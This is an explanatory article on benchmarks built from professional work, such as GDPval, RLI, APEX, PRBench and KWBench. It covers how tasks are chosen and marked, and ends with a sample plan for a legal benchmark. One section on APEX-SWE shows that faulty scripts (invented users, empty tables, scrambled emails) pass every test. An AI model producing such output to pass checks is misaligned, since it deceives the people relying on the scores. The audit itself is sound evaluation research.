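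Researchers cannot calculate how benchmark scores correlate with performance on work that no benchmark tests. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check, so their scores may rise together partly because they share a format. Managing people or negotiating over several weeks might depend on different abilities. If benchmarks contain almost no such work, even a very high average correlation between them is not evidence that their scores predict performance on it.

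A correlation between programming and legal ability that held for past models can weaken if developers later put most of their effort into improving programming ability while legal ability stays the same.

Benchmark makers can test the defence by writing a modest number of questions in the field they care about. They would use older models to work out how programming scores relate to scores on the new questions, then use that relationship to predict the scores of newer models. In the table, the older models all score five points lower on law than on programming. Applying that gap to the newer models gives predicted law scores of 83%, 85% and 87%, which put the models in the wrong order, and the last prediction is 11 points too high. If the predictions were consistently accurate for new models from several developers, programming could reasonably stand in for that field, at least until training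 methods changed.

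## Building benchmarks from professional tasks

Benchmark makers who don't want to use programming as a proxy for other work can collect tasks from the people who do that work, as several groups did in 2025. These tasks resemble real work much more than exam questions do, but the makers still had to choose whose work to include, which parts of it would fit into a prompt and how hard the tasks should be.

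### How four benchmarks choose their tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it selects the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, after weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

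Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. The benchmark excludes manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

GDPval selects occupations by economic weight but gives each one the same number of tasks, so each makes up 2.3% of the score regardless of how many people it employs.

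Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) mostly from samples of past work they bought from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for online projects. Each sample includes a brief, the input files and the finished work. Freelancers supplied 550 projects, and the final set has 240. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

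The makers excluded physical work, teamwork, projects that need contact with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelancers chose which old projects to sell, for an average of $41 each, so the set isn't a random sample of the market, but its average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

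*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, by Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), has 50 cases for each of four highly paid professions. The team recruited investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors, many from famous firms and hospitals. These experts listed the three to five most common tasks in their working day, and the team used the lists to guide the prompts. The source documents for each case had to total no more than 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), which rules out a large case file.

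*PRBench* has 600 finance questions and 500 law questions. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals for questions that they or their peers would care about, or that clients had asked them. The researchers discouraged exam-like questions and required each question to involve substantial analysis or creative thinking, so the benchmark lacks quick, routine queries.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score counts | Best score at launch | Later best score |
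|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | Deliverables that experts judge at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
| RLI | 240 | Projects that a reasonable client would accept, done at least as well as the freelancer's | 2.5% | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX | 200 | Share of the items on a checklist that the answer meets | 64.2% | – |
| PRBench | 1,100 | Weighted checklist points | 51% in finance, 50% in law | – |

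These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared. GPT-5 met 64.2% of APEX's checklist items, beat the professional outright on 39.0% of GDPval's public tasks and completed 1.7% of RLI's projects. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since RLI's projects are longer and need more visual work. The rest comes from the marking, because a checklist gives partial credit for work that a client would reject. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists for RLI and found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

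For GDPval, experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which, and spend more than an hour on each comparison. Two experts agree on 71% of comparisons. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report a later score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

RLI's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable, and three of them voted on each one. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful marking because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex, so the agreement rate matters more now that scores are much higher.

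The rise on RLI amounts to going from 6 completed projects to 99. Better tools explain some of it. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests gave models one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports pairing newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software a model works through. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so the models themselves have almost certainly improved a great deal. The same table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of about one project.

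The percentage of projects a system completes can also overstate the value of its work. At launch, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

For APEX and PRBench, the launch scores describe models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Selecting for difficulty

Benchmark makers still select tasks by difficulty when the tasks come from professionals. GDPval's reviewers applied at least a basic filter for complexity. Contributors to APEX started 300 prompts, and reviewers approved 200, partly based on whether they were challenging enough. The company behind APEX later used language models to help make the tasks harder for another benchmark, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham put the best score on APEX-Agents at 30% in February 2026. They think it is unclear how much making the tasks harder also made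 them unrepresentative of real work.

Akyürek and colleagues ranked the PRBench questions in each field by the average score of the 20 models they tested. They put the lower-scoring half into a "Hard" subset, with 300 questions in finance and 250 in law. The best score in finance dropped from 0.51 on the full set to 0.39 on the Hard subset, and the best score in law dropped from 0.50 to 0.37. By subtraction, a model with those scores would get about 0.63 on the easier half of either field.

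Scale AI, which built PRBench, interprets the drop as evidence that many models handle standard professional questions but "stumble when faced with true complexity". The drop alone doesn't show this, because the Hard subset contains only questions the models did badly on. Complexity may explain the low average, but so could a checklist that penalizes reasonable answers. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's checklist items. If all the disputed items were in the harder half, they would make up about 12% of it.

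Selecting questions by averaging results over 20 models is less subject to chance than keeping whatever one model fails, though the selection used the same models that are ranked. A strength of PRBench is that it publishes scores for both the full set and the selected questions, so readers can see how much the selection changed the results. The full set still doesn't represent everyday legal or financial work, because contributors were asked for demanding questions.

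*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is designed to test whether a model recognizes what kind of problem it faces before it starts to solve it. Of the 223 tasks, 185 come from real professional incidents and 38 from other benchmarks. In each task, the obvious approach is wrong, and the prompt gives no hint of this.

One task asks for a performance improvement plan for a skilled engineer who has driven colleagues away. The files show that he once sued an employer and that he alone runs three critical systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero. Such a plan might tell him to take part in code reviews, but he could later argue in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate. The task also requires the plan to make him document the systems before he leaves.

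Maloo predicted the likely mistakes first and then wrote the marking criteria to catch them. An answer must meet about five mandatory criteria, and missing any of them gives a score of zero. If it meets them all,

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g and i are the shares of two further sets of criteria that the answer meets, one for depth and one for excellence.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9%). GPT-5.4 came second with 47 passes. Both models passed the same 26 tasks, which is 31.7% of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed. This overlap would have been 77% if GPT-5.4 had passed only tasks that Opus also passed, and about 14% if their passes had been unrelated.

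On the tasks where Opus scored zero, it still met about 60% of the depth criteria, so many of its failures were well-organized answers to the wrong question. A manager could easily miss that kind of error. The low overlap suggests that a second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. But someone who consulted both would get at least one passing answer on only 37% of tasks, and would still have to work out which answer passed.

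Chance may explain part of the low overlap. Maloo kept each model's best of three runs, and a model may pass different tasks on different runs. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much of the low overlap is due to chance. Maloo also argues that models know the relevant ideas but don't apply them without prompting. Repeating the tasks with a hint would test this, and Maloo lists it as future work.

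The 27.9% doesn't estimate how often a model succeeds at ordinary professional work, for three reasons. Every task contains a trap, and nobody knows how common such traps are. The marking rule is so strict that a model that met each of five criteria 77.5% of the time, independently, would pass only 28% of tasks. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so experienced professionals might fail many of the tasks too.

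A model's overall success rate depends heavily on how often tasks contain traps. Suppose a model succeeds on 28% of tasks with a trap and 90% of tasks without one. If 5% of a manager's tasks contain a trap, the model succeeds on about 87% of them overall. If 30% do, it succeeds on about 71%.

### What is lost when work becomes a prompt

Turning a job into a prompt usually removes the work of **gathering materials**. A lawyer writing a memo must find the contract and check which version the client signed. GDPval and RLI supply only the information a task needs, although some GDPval tasks also require web research. APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect because its folders contain duplicate files, half-finished work and documents about unrelated clients.

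PRBench's questions can be answered without outside sources, and its scores don't predict how well a model uses such sources. With web search, o3's score on the Hard law questions rose from 0.35 to 0.40, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the Hard finance questions fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models whose scores fell relied too much on search results instead of giving a coherent answer.

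Turning professional work into a prompt also tends to clarify goals that were unclear. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect by cutting GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to the published scores, but it shows that precise instructions raise those scores.

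Benchmarks built from professional tasks mostly leave out interaction with other people. RLI excludes tutoring and project management, and GDPval excludes communication between people. About 30% of PRBench's prompts are conversations with several turns, but other models wrote the assistant's earlier replies. The model under test writes only the last reply, so it can't ask a client a question and use the answer.

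Some **results resist checking**, and benchmark makers tend to avoid them. The success of a marketing plan or a legal strategy may take years to become clear. Even a result that an expert can judge today takes time to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average task in GDPval's public set and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a person, in roughly four minutes. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the 61% that didn't beat the professional's, the average time is

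4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than doing the work without a model. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a report that is slightly less detailed than the professional's.

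### Recording what a score checks

Benchmark makers can't avoid all these losses, but they can record them. Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record with four fields and apply it to APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one of its tasks, the model must write a script that uploads users.csv, a list of users, to a simulated cloud storage service.

| Field | Question it answers | The upload task |
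|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | What kind of work does the task stand for? | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the model work? | It has the file, login details and a running storage service; the task starts from a written request and ends before deployment |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | A working script and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
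| Evaluated result | What does the score check? | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

The last two rows don't match, because no test compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to show what this allows. One uploaded invented users, another only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. With one added check that compared the rows with the original file, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

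Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the task itself required the correct rows. They call a requirement a scope boundary if it comes from the wider job and the benchmark never claimed to test it. For example, one GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risk of grant applicants. In a real office, someone would also have to approve the tool and archive it. GDPval's score is still valid for the quality of the tool, but it isn't evidence that a model could manage the whole grant review. Benchmark makers should fix an evaluation gap or narrow their claim, but they only need to state a scope boundary clearly.

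Hua and colleagues checked how common such gaps are by reading the tests for all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, which involve connecting several services.

| How much of the source-based content the tests check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All of it | 12 |
| Some of it | 10 |
| None of it | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, a model could therefore alter data that should match the source and still pass every test. A script could pass one of these tasks without using the customer support system, by uploading an empty table and reporting that it had archived no tickets. A whole table is harder to write a test for than a single ticket number, and 11 of the 13 tasks ask for a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks ask for a single record or value.

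The finding looks reliable. Two researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25, then settled the other four. They confirmed the problem by running faulty scripts for two tasks and judged the others from the test code. However, the audit shows only that wrong output could pass, not that models have produced such output. Most scripts that pass may well be correct. APEX-SWE's makers could measure the effect by running stricter tests on the models' saved scripts.

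If a benchmark has both weak tests that pass bad work and wrong answer keys that fail good work, the errors could offset each other and produce a plausible average even though many individual marks are wrong.

### A plan for a 300-prompt legal benchmark

Suppose a law firm wants to know how well different models would do the written work of its junior lawyers. It is limited to 300 prompts, so it plans a representative part with 200 prompts to estimate success on ordinary work and a hard part with 100 to tell strong models apart. All the figures for the firm and its models are invented.

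The firm starts with its time records. Junior lawyers spend 25% of their hours in meetings, negotiations and court, which the benchmark can't test, so the firm notes that its scores apply to at most 75% of their working time. It uses the remaining hours to set the mix of tasks in the representative part of the benchmark.

| Kind of work | Share of the remaining hours | Representative prompts |
|---|---|---|
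| Research memos | 30% | 60 |
| Drafting contracts and letters | 30% | 60 |
| Reviewing documents | 25% | 50 |
| Written advice to clients | 15% | 30 |

A benchmark for a public chatbot would need a much larger share of questions from people who aren't lawyers. In PRBench's law section, 47% of the questions are from a non-expert's point of view.

**Collecting the prompts.** The firm draws 500 finished pieces of work at random from the past year's files, with the same shares for each kind of work. A lawyer turns each one into a prompt, keeping the original request's wording and leaving irrelevant documents in the folder. The lawyer removes confidential details and fills in Hua and colleagues' four fields. The required work product then becomes a short list of pass-or-fail requirements, such as naming every party to a contract or citing the law currently in force.

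To test the marking, a second lawyer makes a few flawed copies of a good answer to each prompt, perhaps with a wrong deadline, a missing party or a repealed statute. If a flawed copy passes, the requirements need another check.

Language models could do some of the marking, but the firm should be careful. APEX's panel of three models agreed with experts on 84.3% of the checklist items in law, the lowest rate of its four professions. If disagreements were independent, the panel would match the experts on every item of a five-item checklist only 43% of the time. Lawyers should therefore mark at least a random sample of the answers, and all of them if the panel often disagrees with the lawyers on that sample.

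Before anyone runs a model, the firm randomly picks 200 of the 500 prompts for the representative part, following the table. It can remove a prompt for being faulty, but never for being too easy.

**Choosing the hard prompts.** The firm then runs models from several developers on the other 300 prompts, three times each, and ranks the prompts by average pass rate. A lawyer who hasn't seen the requirements attempts each of the lowest-scoring prompts. If the lawyer's answer reveals a fault in the prompt or the requirements, the firm replaces that prompt with the next-lowest-scoring one, until it has 100. To limit the bias against the models used in this screening, the firm scores each of them on prompts chosen without that model's results.

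Because the hard prompts come from the same random pool, a model's score on them reflects its performance on roughly the hardest third of the firm's written work, as judged by the results of the models that did the screening. The firm also publishes the mix of task types among the hard prompts, since most of them might be research memos.

Two new models, S and T, then take the test.

| | Representative part (200) | Hard part (100) | All 300 combined |
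|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 72% | 35% | 59.7% |
| Model T | 68% | 47% | 61.0% |

The firm should not publish the combined score. About a third of the representative prompts are already hard, so adding 100 more hard ones raises the share of hard prompts to about 56%. The combined score therefore doesn't estimate success on any real mix of work. T ranks first on it, although S did better on the representative prompts.

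The firm compares the two models prompt by prompt. If their results differ on 30% of the hard prompts, the 95% interval for T's 12-point lead runs from 1.5 to 22.5 points, so T is probably better at hard legal work. If their results differ on 20% of the representative prompts, the interval for S's four-point lead runs from −2.2 to 10.2 points, so either model could be better at ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point lead, the firm would need about 970 representative prompts.
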